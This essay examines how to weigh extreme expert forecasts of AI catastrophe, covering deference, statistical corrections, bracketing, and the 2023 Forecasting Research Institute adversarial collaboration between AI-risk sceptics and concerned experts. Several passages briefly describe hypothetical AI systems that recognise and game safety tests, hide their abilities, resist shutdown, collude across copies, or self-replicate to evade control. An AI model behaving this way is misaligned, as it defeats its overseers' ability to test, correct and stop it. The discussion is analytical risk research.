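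The next set of tournament questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* helped popularise fears about AI, will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does, the likelihood ratio will be 9 in the experts' favour; if he doesn't, it will be only about 1.09 in the superforecasters' favour. Either way, the two groups could still disagree about whether such a system would kill anyone.

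## How an extreme view can inform without being believed

A poor forecasting record is a reason not to adopt an expert's p(doom), since that number is only as good as the judgement behind it. The expert may still be worth reading, though, because they could point out something that others have missed, such as a way for an AI system to escape human control or an obstacle that would slow it down. Other people can check such a point, so it can be valuable even when the person who raises it is badly overconfident.

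Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that companies will build an AI system capable of causing a catastrophe, and a 20% chance that safety tests will then fail to catch it, which puts the risk at 2%. An expert with a p(doom) of 95% points out that a capable system might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. The reader had not thought of this, finds it plausible, and raises the chance that the tests fail from 20% to 50%, which brings the risk to 5%. The reader did not use the expert's 95% to make this change, and should have made the same change if an optimist had raised the point.

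Knowing the reason also helps the reader respond to news. *Dangers of deference* (2022), an online essay, points out that people who borrow an opinion can't update it correctly, because they lack the detailed thinking that produced it. If researchers found a way to stop systems from recognising tests, the reader in the example would know which number to lower, while someone who had copied the 95% would not. The essay suggests treating other people's opinions as challenges to investigate.

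*Epistemic deference*, a short online note, cites the maxim that "arguments screen off authority", meaning that once a person fully understands an argument, it no longer matters who made it. But full understanding includes knowing why other people reject the argument, which few outsiders know. So a speaker's reliability still matters a little when they give reasons, though much less than when they give only a number.

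### The case for reading unreliable thinkers

Alexander (2019), in *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out*, imagines a box that produces scientific hypotheses, half of them false and half as important as relativity. Alexander thinks this would be the most valuable object in the world, and probably still would be if only 1% of the hypotheses were true, because testing an idea is much easier than having it. If the astronomer Arthur Eddington had not tested relativity, somebody else would have, but few people could have come up with it as Einstein did.

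Some great scientists resemble the box. Isaac Newton spent years looking for codes in the Bible, and Alexander suspects that the same sensitivity to hidden patterns led Newton to both the codes and the theory of gravity. Physicists could use the theory and ignore the codes. Alexander therefore recommends what Alyssa Vance calls positive selection, in which one good original idea makes a person worth reading, over negative selection, in which one bad idea rules them out.

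Alexander used Steven Pinker as one example. He had heard people say they had lost all respect for Pinker because of his remarks about AI. He replied that respect was irrelevant, and that Pinker was useful if he produced arguments his readers wouldn't have thought of themselves. In the discussion under the essay, Alexander agreed that Pinker gets basic facts about AI wrong, but said Pinker had helped him discover *The Nurture Assumption*, a book that became very important to him.

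The box is so valuable because scientists can check its hypotheses and lose little when one is false. Let q be the share of a thinker's ideas that are good, V the value of a good idea, c the cost of examining an idea, m the chance that the reader accepts a bad one, and H the harm this does. If the reader recognises every good idea, the expected gain from examining one is

qV − c − (1 − q)mH

Suppose 5% of a thinker's ideas are good, each good one saves the reader 100 hours of work, and examining any idea takes an hour. A reader who catches every error gains four hours per idea on average. A reader who accepts a fifth of the bad ideas, and wastes 30 hours on each of those, loses 1.7 hours per idea on average and would do better to read a more conventional author.

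Alexander admits that when somebody with 99 stupid ideas has one that seems good, it is more likely to contain a flaw the reader hasn't noticed. How much more likely depends on how well the reader can tell good ideas from bad. Suppose a reader approves of 90% of good ideas and 10% of bad ones. If half of a thinker's ideas are good, an idea the reader approves of has a 90% chance of being good. If only one in a hundred is good, the chance falls to about 8%. But if the reader could run an experiment that only one bad idea in 10,000 would pass, the chance would be about 99% even for a thinker with one good idea in a hundred.

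No such experiment exists for most arguments about AI catastrophe. Alexander himself advises people to read someone who reliably represents the conventional wisdom if they can't tell when an author is wrong. Many non-experts can't tell, and AI risk has no conventional wisdom for them to fall back on. But they can rely on the opposing camp to check an argument. Informed sceptics have the knowledge and the motive to find flaws in an alarmed writer's argument, and alarmed experts can do the same for a sceptic's. If the best critics have tried to answer an argument and only restated their own position, the argument has passed a harder test than most readers could devise.

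### Dishonesty, costly errors and substitutes

A commenter on Alexander's essay regretted having often made the same case. The commenter had urged people to listen to a man with original ideas without warning them that he was sometimes dishonest. A skilled manipulator can confuse readers for a long time, and readers need other people's warnings because they can't expect to notice every trick themselves. The commenter still thought that honest thinkers should get a hearing even when their hypotheses are mistaken. The commenter later wrote that they would now word the comment differently.

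Alexander mostly agreed. He had been thinking about books, whereas charisma has more power in person, and he wished he had included more warnings. He also saw no way to aim his advice only at people who are hard to fool, because gullible people don't know they are gullible. In the AI debate, an expert who repeatedly misreports what opponents said should therefore lose readers' attention sooner than one whose honest forecasts failed.

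*Judge them by their topics* (2018), a blog post, objects instead that on risky topics, a thinker's careless errors tend to harm vulnerable people. Alexander's list of brilliant people with terrible ideas includes Newton, whose Bible codes harmed almost nobody, but also the biologist Lynn Margulis, who doubted that HIV causes AIDS. Anyone who believed her might have refused life-saving treatment.

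Both overestimating and underestimating AI risk can do harm. Ben Garfinkel warns in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that excessive fear can make people anxious, draw effort away from other dangers, and damage the reputation of those working on the problem. Excessive calm could leave everybody without protection. But these harms come from believing a claim and acting on it, whereas examining the claim takes an afternoon. A reader can therefore read widely while staying strict about which claims to act on.

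Original thinkers may also be less scarce than Alexander assumes. *Why Your Best Ideas Aren't Original* (Epstein and Thompson, 2026) draws on the history of multiple discovery in science, in which several people arrive at the same idea separately. If others would have had the idea anyway, readers lose less by ignoring one unreliable source.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, similarly thinks that without Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom might well have published *Superintelligence* anyway, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell might well have given the same talks. Richard Ngo had earlier told Garfinkel that hindsight makes it hard to see how much worse other people would have been at inventing the arguments. Even if Ngo is right about the past, a reader today can find much of the alarmed case in the work of people with fewer failed predictions. Alexander likewise says Pinker was once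 an important source for him but is no longer necessary.

### Less weight, or a corrected view

Ngo and Shah joined the discussion under Garfinkel's post, where the main dispute was how much weight Yudkowsky's views deserve. Garfinkel, Ngo and Shah all considered him overconfident. Garfinkel proposed reading Yudkowsky's arguments but giving his probability no extra weight. Ngo preferred to correct for the overconfidence and then give the corrected view substantial weight, because he thinks few people have a coherent view of where AI is heading.

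Ngo used a small calculation to argue that the weight matters less than people think. Imagine an organisation that would improve Yudkowsky's health so that he could do more research. Ngo assumes that its value depends mainly on the chance that a few key claims behind that research are true. Yudkowsky puts this chance at 90%, Ngo puts it at 10%, and for simplicity every other researcher agrees with Ngo. A donor who gives Yudkowsky no special weight will use a figure of about 0.1. A donor who takes Ngo's advice might halve Yudkowsky's 90% and give the result a weight of 30%, which produces

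0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205

The organisation now looks about twice as valuable. Ngo thinks a factor of two should rarely change a grant decision in AI safety, where the other uncertainties are much larger. He later said his own credence in Yudkowsky's worldview was more like 15 or 20%. With 20% instead of 10%, the two donors' figures would differ by a factor of only 1.4.

Shah replied that real choices can differ by orders of magnitude. Preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone is only useful if AI doesn't kill everyone anyway. Shah had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the risk from AI at 99.99%. On that view, the pandemic work would matter in one future out of 10,000. Somebody with a p(doom) below 50% thinks it would matter in more than half, so the two would disagree about its value by a factor of more than 5,000. Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky's real figure was nearer 95%,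 which would still leave them disagreeing by a factor of more than ten.

Shah also objected to the method. Suppose one donor is 70% confident in the people who recommend treating children for intestinal worms, and another is 50% confident. Neither donor can use the ratio of 1.4 to compare treatment with giving poor families cash, because that comparison depends on how much good the treatment does if its supporters are right. Ngo's calculation also leaves out how much Yudkowsky's research would achieve if he were right.

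The differences in Shah's examples are biggest when a reader adopts one expert's number outright. A reader who gives Yudkowsky's 99.99% a weight of 30%, and an estimate of 10% a weight of 70%, has a p(doom) of 37%. For this reader, the pandemic work keeps 63% of its value, compared with 90% for someone who ignores Yudkowsky.

But even a factor of two can reverse a choice. Suppose one project is worth 1,000 units if Yudkowsky is right and 1 if he is wrong, and another is worth 150 in either case. At a 10% credence in Yudkowsky's view, the first project is worth about 101 units, so the second is better. At 20%, the first is worth about 201, so it is better. Ngo and Shah disagree about how often decisions are this close, and neither had any data.

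Ngo's reason for giving the corrected view so much weight is also open to doubt. Shah thinks most experts are already coherent within their own field, and points out that many popular science books contain coherent but wrong theories. Coherence makes a view easier to learn from, but it is weak evidence that the view is true.

Shah and Ngo were partly thinking of different users. Shah said Ngo's position focused too much on research, because a researcher mainly needs to know which ideas to pursue, while someone allocating money today also needs probabilities. Garfinkel likewise said it is important to know whether the risk is 5% or 99%. Ngo then suggested combining people's advice instead of their credences, but a reader who wants an estimate of the risk still has to decide what to do with a figure like 99%.

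### A correction for both ends

Ngo's halving can't be a general rule. It turns an alarmed expert's 90% into a moderate 45%, but it would turn a dismissive expert's 0.01% into 0.005%, which is even more extreme.

Halving the log-odds, which is the same as taking the square root of the odds, avoids this problem. An estimate of 99% means odds of 99 to 1, and the square root is about 10 to 1, or 91%. An estimate of 0.01% means odds of 1 to 9,999, and the square root is about 1 to 100, or 1%.

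| Stated credence | Half the probability | Half the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 50% | 97% |
| 99% | 49.5% | 91% |
| 90% | 45% | 75% |
| 10% | 5% | 25% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 1% |

As with extremising, this treats the two ends alike only if 50% is a sensible starting point. It also raises the median AI researcher's estimate from 10% to 25%, though few people would call that researcher overconfidently dismissive. A reader who thinks an uninformed person should start from 1% can instead halve each estimate's distance from 1%. The 99% then becomes 50%, and the 0.01% becomes 0.1%. The alarmed expert's estimate moves much more because 99% is much further from 1% than 0.01% is.

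The best justification for the size of a correction would be the speaker's own record. If the events that someone called 99% likely happened only 91% of the time, halving the log-odds would be right for that person. But it takes many forecasts to establish such a record. Someone whose 99% forecasts come true 91% of the time still has about a 15% chance of getting 20 in a row right. At the dismissive end, telling a true 0.01% from a true 1% would take several hundred forecasts. No expert on AI risk has published anything like that many, and forecasts of ordinary events might not show how a person judges extinction. Yudkowsky's failed early predictions suggest that his estimates need some correction, but they don't show whether to divide his log-odds by 1.5, by 4, or by the factor of two that Ngo used only as an illustration.

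A reader without such a record can instead ask how likely it is that the speaker's whole argument is unsound. Call this chance e, the speaker's probability p, and the probability the reader would give without the argument r. The corrected figure is

(1 − e)p + er

If an expert's argument has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the risk would be 5% in that case, an estimate of 99% falls to 89.6%, while an estimate of 0.01% rises to about 0.5%, some fifty times higher. The low estimate rises so much because even a small chance that the argument is wrong is far larger than the risk the dismissive expert allowed for. Without evidence that one expert's argument is shakier than the other's, the reader should assume the same chance of error for both.

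Correcting a number can also count the same disagreement twice, if a reader shrinks an expert's estimate because colleagues disagree and then averages it with the colleagues' estimates. Ngo notes that some people publish their independent impressions while others publish all-things-considered views, and that those who publish independent impressions will look more overconfident. The two can differ a lot, as they do for Geoffrey Hinton, whose independent estimate is above 50% and whose all-things-considered estimate is 10 to 20%.

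### When the worst forecast improves the average

An inaccurate forecast can still improve an average. *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (Larrick and Soll, 2006) calls it bracketing when two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth.

Suppose AI will outperform people at most jobs in 12 years. One expert predicts 10 years and another predicts 20, so they are wrong by two and eight years, or five on average. The mean of their forecasts is 15 years, which is wrong by three. If they had predicted 16 and 20, they would have been wrong by six years on average, and so would their mean of 18. Averaging helps in the first case because one forecast is too early and the other too late, so their errors partly cancel.

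In experiments, Larrick and Soll found that people often believe averaging several judges' estimates is no more accurate than relying on a typical judge, even though it must be more accurate whenever the estimates fall on both sides of the truth, which is called bracketing. People made this mistake less often when bracketing was more frequent or easier to see.

Yaniv (2012) explains the benefit by dividing an estimate into the truth, a random error and a constant bias. Averaging shrinks the random errors, but if everyone is biased in the same direction, the average will be too. A person with a different bias may then help more than another expert from the same school.

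An identity popularised by the social scientist Scott Page shows exactly how much. If the forecasts are x₁ to xₙ, their mean is m and the truth is T, then

(m − T)² = (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − T)² − (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − m)²

The squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. So the average is more accurate when the individual forecasts are accurate, and also when they differ from each other.

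Suppose the truth is still 12 years and three experts predict 17, 19 and 21. Their mean is 19, which is seven years too high. A fourth expert predicts two years, which is off by ten and is the worst forecast of the four. But including it lowers the mean to 14.75 and cuts the error to 2.75 years.

| | Average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 17, 19 and 21 | 51.7 | 2.7 | 49 |
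| With the forecast of 2 added | 63.75 | 56.2 | 7.6 |

The new forecast makes the experts less accurate on average, but it increases the variance of their forecasts by much more. If the truth had been 19 years, the mean of the first three forecasts would have been exactly right, and adding the fourth would have moved it off by more than four years. Adding the two-year forecast makes the mean more accurate if the truth is below about 16.9 years and less accurate if it is above. A reader can therefore include this forecast without believing that the truth is anywhere near two years, as long as they have reason to think the other experts' mean is too high by more than about two years.

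The identity holds for any set of forecasts, so it can't show that a particular panel is accurate. A reader can calculate the variance from the forecasts alone, but not the average error, which depends on the truth. Adding cranks to the panel would also raise the variance.

Bracketing is also less helpful for p(doom) itself. A catastrophe either happens or it doesn't, so the outcome is 1 or 0 and can never fall between two forecasters' probabilities. If one forecaster says 0.12%, another says 20%, and humanity survives, their mean of about 10% will score better than the 20% but worse than the 0.12%. Extreme forecasts are more useful in averages of quantities that can turn out higher or lower than predicted, such as the date of a new capability or the cost of building it.

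### What to take from each camp

A reader can learn from both sides of Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Robin Hanson without adopting either forecast. According to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Yudkowsky expected a sudden breakthrough partly because a small improvement in brain design seems to separate people from chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees can't compete with us in any science. Someone who rejects his forecast can still conclude that a modest change in design might greatly increase what an AI system can do. The same reader could accept Hanson's point that AI also needs a lot of computing power and data. Together, these points suggest that a sudden jump is possible but would probably need large data centres, which governments can find and inspect.

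Alarmed experts are most useful for their list of ways that control of an AI system might fail. The system might hide its abilities during tests or resist being switched off. Competing companies might release it before they understand it, or several copies might work together to get around a restriction that would stop one. The most useful contribution from dismissive experts is the obstacles and slow steps that these scenarios leave out. A system may have to wait for experimental results, get equipment, keep its computers running and avoid mistakes that alert people. Businesses may take years to give it access to anything important.

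Suppose a reader knows of one route to catastrophe, with three steps whose chances are 50%, 40% and 20%, which multiply to 4%. An alarmed expert describes a separate route that the reader puts at 3%. If the routes are independent, the total risk is 1 − (0.96 × 0.97), or about 6.9%. A dismissive expert then points out that on either route the system would have to go unnoticed for several months, which the reader thinks is 30% likely. The chances of the two routes fall to 1.2% and 0.9%, and the total risk falls to about 2.1%. The reader has learned from both experts without using either one's p(doom).

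An estimate of the risk depends on which steps and routes are chosen, not on their order. Dividing a catastrophe into ten steps with a 70% chance each makes it look unlikely, with a total risk of less than 3%. Those chances seem generous, but the later steps may be close to certain once a system has succeeded at the first few. Listing ten routes to catastrophe at 5% each makes it look likely, because the total is 40% if the routes are independent. But if all ten require developers to overlook the same warning sign, the total could be little more than 5%. Ngo makes a similar point about estimates with several variables, where a reader can't tell whether the errors are correlated without knowing the experts' reasons. Each step therefore needs a probability that assumes the earlier ones have happened, and routes that depend on the same failure should be grouped together.

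## Finding the claims that divide the two camps

A reader can list the steps that would lead to a catastrophe and ask experts from both camps for a probability at each step. The reader can then judge the claims on which the experts disagree instead of averaging their conclusions.

Suppose an alarmed and a dismissive expert accept the same five steps, and each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

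| Step | Alarmed | Dismissive | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people at most mental work by 2100 | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| Some systems develop goals that conflict with human survival | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Developers fail to notice or correct this | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Governments and companies fail to contain the systems | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| Humanity dies out or never recovers | 75% | 25% | 3 |
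| All five | 14.6% | 1.1% | 13.5 |

These two would agree, or disagree only mildly, through most of a conversation about AI. But one thinks a catastrophe is more than 13 times as likely as the other does, because the ratios between their estimates multiply.

The ratios also show which step is most worth investigating. If the alarmed expert adopted the dismissive expert's figure for the last step, their estimate would fall from 14.6% to 4.9%, but doing so for the second step would only lower it to 9.7%. A reader who agreed with the alarmed expert about goals and their correction, and with the dismissive one about containment and survival, would arrive at 2.4%, while the mean of the two experts' final estimates is 7.8%.

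Different kinds of claim need different kinds of evidence. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on the AI risk debate on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Whether current systems resist being switched off is a factual question that experiments can help answer. Experiments cannot settle the moral question of whether it would be a loss if people gradually handed the future to AI successors they had chosen.

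### Linked steps and missing routes

Multiplying the steps gives a wrong answer if a hidden cause links them and the probabilities ignore it. Suppose an expert puts each of three steps at 30%, which multiply to 2.7%. But the 30% is an average. The expert thinks there is a 20% chance that advanced AI is very hard to control, which would make each step 90% likely, and an 80% chance that it is fairly easy, which would make each step 15% likely. The probability of all three is then

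0.2 × 0.9³ + 0.8 × 0.15³ = 14.9%

This is more than five times the first answer, though the expert hasn't changed their mind about any single step. Links between steps can also lower the total. For example, a system that misbehaves visibly may frighten governments into acting, which makes the next step less likely.

The other common error is to describe only one route to an outcome. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that sceptics and people concerned about AI made the same argument in opposite directions. The sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned said that many things would have to go right for it to survive. If there are five requirements, each with a 50% chance of being met, the sceptics' version gives a 3% chance of extinction and the concerned version gives 97%. Each version counts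 every departure from its single path as the opposite outcome. It is safer to list mutually exclusive outcomes that cover every possibility and check that their probabilities add up to 100%.

Estimating the risk from each route to extinction separately can show that two camps fear different things. In the same project, the median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100, 3% that it would do so unintentionally, and 0.5% that people would use AI to do it. The sceptics' medians were 0.02%, 0.01% and 0.03%. A proof that AI would never deliberately cause extinction would therefore remove most of the risk the concerned participants see, but only about a third of the risk the sceptics see.

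### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

These figures come from a follow-up to the 2022 tournament on existential risk, where months of argument had changed few minds. Critics suspected that the participants had not engaged enough and that many superforecasters had seen little of the arguments for AI risk.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. It published the results in March 2024.

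The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended or approved these participants. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31.

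The participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a call with someone from the other group, in which the pair had to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A future in which AI took permanent control but left billions of people alive and prosperous would not count, so these estimates are not directly comparable with those in the AI Impacts survey.

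| | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points. In odds, it fell from a factor of about 330 to a factor of about 210, which is still very large. Whether the sceptics' estimates rose or fell depends on the average used, because their median rose slightly while their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

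Little of the change came from persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six attributed this to governments and the public taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, which they would have noticed anyway. One said they better understood how often other species had died out after humans arrived.

The participants also estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 32% among the concerned and 1% among the sceptics. If we treat such a disaster as a step on the way to an existential catastrophe, the concerned thought it would lead to one about 60% of the time, and the sceptics about 12%. The groups therefore differed by a factor of five on this step, but by a factor of 32 on the disaster itself. The calculation is rough, since the medians for the two questions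 may come from different people. But it suggests that the groups disagreed mainly about whether such a disaster would happen, rather than whether it would lead to an existential catastrophe.

The organisers chose 22 people partly because they disagreed and could discuss it well, so the project can't show how common either view is among experts. They also recruited nobody to represent the large group who would answer between 1% and 10%.

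### Whether they understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. One was that participants hadn't engaged properly or didn't understand each other. In a survey at the end, everyone listed the best arguments for both sides, and the lists matched well. The concerned knew that the sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and thought it would be very hard to kill everyone. The sceptics knew that the concerned expected AI systems with many different goals to seek power, and companies to cut corners.

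The organisers call this moderate evidence against misunderstanding, which seems right because someone can summarise a theory without seeing why anybody finds it convincing, and some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them. Seven of the sceptics and six of the concerned were satisfied with the other group.

The exchange was also lopsided. The sceptics read Holden Karnofsky's essays on why this may be the most important century, and most of them attended sessions with AI risk experts. The concerned had no comparable reading or sessions on the sceptical case, and they spent less than half as many hours on the project. The exchange was therefore a better test of whether more information would alarm the sceptics than of whether it would reassure the concerned.

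### What makes a crux valuable

Another explanation was that the two groups expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, there should be good cruxes, which are questions with plausible answers that would change someone's view of the main claim a lot.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% and thinks some reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the estimate will fall to 6.2%. If it doesn't, the estimate will rise to 29.7%. These figures have to fit together:

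25% = 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%

The present estimate should be the average of the two possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each is. Someone who expects to say 20% whatever happens should say 20% now.

To put a value on the crux, we can measure uncertainty by entropy:

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Entropy is zero for a person who is certain and highest for one who says 50%. At the participant's 25%, it is 0.562. Learning the answer to the crux has a 20% chance of lowering it to 0.232 and an 80% chance of raising it to 0.608, which averages 0.533. The answer therefore removes about 5% of the participant's uncertainty on average. Learning whether AI will cause a catastrophe would remove all of it.

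For the median concerned participant, the project's most informative question removed about this much uncertainty. For the median sceptic, the best question removed nearly 10% of their uncertainty, which is like a person at 1% expecting to move to either 3.37% or 0.41%. That share is larger, but the sceptics had much less uncertainty to begin with.

Someone with a very low estimate of the risk can't consistently expect to raise it a lot. If they put the risk at 0.1%, they can think there is at most a 10% chance that they will later put it at 1% or more, since otherwise the average of their possible future estimates, weighted by likelihood, would exceed 0.1%.

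### The cruxes they found

The organisers and participants collected about 250 ideas, from which the organisers chose 33 for ten-minute forecasts and a few for longer work. The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside a controlled setting. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, no crux was better than this one.

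Two pseudonymous participants, Blake and Yael, illustrate this. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%. If METR reported these abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake only to 0.22%, which would widen their disagreement. If 2030 passed without such a report, Yael would go down to 19.4% and Blake would hardly move. Both thought the second outcome more likely, so on average they could expect the gap to shrink by about 5%, or roughly one percentage point, with most of the narrowing coming from the outcome without a report.

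The cruxes that mattered most to the concerned were about progress in controlling AI, while the sceptics cared most about new lethal technologies and real examples of AI seeking power. Several popular topics had no value as cruxes for the median member of either group, including whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year and whether AI would become a partisan issue. More surprisingly, participants on both sides disagreed about what world economic growth above 15% in a single year would mean. Ten thought it would be a sign of higher risk, eight thought it would be a sign of lower risk, and four saw no connection. The groups also disagreed about how likely such growth was by 2070 (43% against 2%).

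Each group's most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three of five named safety researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would lower their own from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change theirs at all, so this question was expected to widen the gap between the groups more than any other. Deferring to trusted colleagues is reasonable if they would change their minds only for good reasons. But some of the 22 estimates then partly reflected other people's opinions, and an outsider still has to choose whom to trust.

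People who disagree a lot about AI risk can still have a single question that would close much of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues, writing for the Forecasting Research Institute, imagine Alice, who puts the risk at 1%, and Bob, who puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI transforms the economy by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise, but Alice gives that transformation a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Learning whether the transformation will happen would end nearly all of their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic when they suggest that people who disagree a lot probably have no such question, because if they had one they would already disagree less. The real participants in their study had no such question because they disagreed about what the events of the next few years would mean as well as whether they would happen.

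They might still have missed a better question or a combination of questions. Nobody asked how they would respond if several surprising events happened together, and the institute notes that the events are presumably linked.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups came closer on longer-term questions. Both thought AI would probably exceed people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. They also gave similar forecasts of severe harm from AI over a thousand years, including harm short of extinction, but disagreed about when it would come.

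| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Whole period | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics' separate medians add up to more than 30% because a different person can give the median answer to each question. The concerned group placed nearly all of the danger in this century, while the sceptics thought the next century was more dangerous.

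Timing therefore explains part of the disagreement. The concerned expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Sceptics thought that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind, and that society might decide not to use powerful AI widely. They gave the last possibility a 20% chance, while the concerned gave it 4%.

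The two camps also disagree about which harms are likely, despite their similar totals. The sceptics thought it more likely than the concerned did that people would misuse AI in ways that badly reduce well-being by 2100. One reader of the results, who otherwise shared the concerned group's estimates, objected to the focus on extinction because they considered it perhaps five times less likely than an extremely bad outcome of some kind. That reader would look far less alarmed in a survey about extinction than in one about disasters.

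### Starting from different comparisons

The last explanation was that the groups had different worldviews, meaning background assumptions that shape a person's answers to many questions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a sudden end to humanity unlikely. The concerned started from cases where more intelligent species wiped out less intelligent ones, which has happened often, as with humans and large mammals on most continents. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps.

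This explanation fits the other results well. It would explain why each side could summarise the other's arguments without accepting them, and why the two sides interpreted the same future events differently. But the evidence for it comes mainly from how participants explained their own views. Researchers can also end up using "a difference in worldview" as a name for whatever disagreement the other explanations don't cover. To test the explanation properly, they could check whether the same people disagree in the same way about slow change and long arguments in subjects unrelated to AI.

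### What an onlooker can conclude

According to *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people with the same priors must end up with the same estimate if they all know each other's current estimates and rationality. The participants knew each other's estimates and remained far apart, so at least one of Aumann's conditions failed. Different priors are the most obvious explanation, and the paper calls the assumption of identical priors doubtful in practice. The participants may also have doubted that their opponents were reasoning well.

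The result makes it less likely that either camp simply hasn't heard the other's case. It also suggests that reading another round of the same arguments will probably not settle the question for an onlooker. They would learn more by asking whether AI resembles earlier technologies or a new species, and what evidence would support either comparison. The result doesn't show that both camps are reasonable, and it gives no reason to expect the truth to lie between them.

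The lack of agreement also doesn't show that the AI debate is unusually irrational. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents whether anyone's beliefs had changed. About 34% described some change, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. The scholars had often learned when each theory holds rather than which theory was right.

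### A joint statement from opposed camps

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, lists what two groups with very different expectations of AI agree on. Three of the people who wrote the *AI 2027* scenario worked on it with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Some of the five had attended a two-day workshop that July to look for strongly held disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none.

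They agree on 11 points, including that nobody has solved the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, so developers should treat every system as possibly misaligned. They also agree that AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and that governments should demand transparency and watch for rapid improvements that a company keeps secret.

The two camps agree on what strong AGI would mean but not on whether it will arrive within the next decade. Strong AGI here is AI that can do virtually everything people do, just as well but faster and cheaper. Both sides expect AI to remain a fairly normal technology until then, and both accept that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. In late 2025, the three *AI 2027* authors had median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its arrival. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in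 many jobs for at least 50 years.

This disagreement depends on whether AI can speed up its own development. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* side says its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is that it expects AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor think progress would still have to wait for feedback from the real world. But they accept that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if such self-improvement occurs, so readers can watch for it.

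This leaves no obvious middle position. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, has a guide to their views that includes a section on why it is hard to find a middle ground with *AI 2027*. If the self-improvement loop either starts or fails to start, a forecast halfway between the two may describe neither future.

Some of the agreement is also on claims that commit neither side to much. The authors say it is "possible" that AI will match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and that none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. Neither statement could easily turn out to be false. The conditional claims and the policy recommendations are more informative, because each side had to concede something to endorse them.

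### Which questions have been answered

Most of the collaboration's cruxes stay open until 2030. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 doesn't by itself settle the METR question, which requires an evaluator to conclude that models have all three abilities. The question's wording may also cause trouble. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement asked what evading a shutdown would involve. It could mean renting servers from several companies and restarting any copy that somebody deletes, or breaking into secure computing centres, which is much harder. If METR reported only the easier version, the two camps might disagree about whether their best crux had come true.

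One question, about AI solving new mathematical problems, may already have a positive answer. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many included proofs that a computer can check, though the company warned that other results could contain errors. The sceptics had thought a positive answer more likely than the concerned group did, at 20% against 10%. But the question was a poor crux, because a positive answer would leave the median sceptic's estimate of the risk at 0.12% and the median concerned participant's at 20%, the same as at the end of the project.

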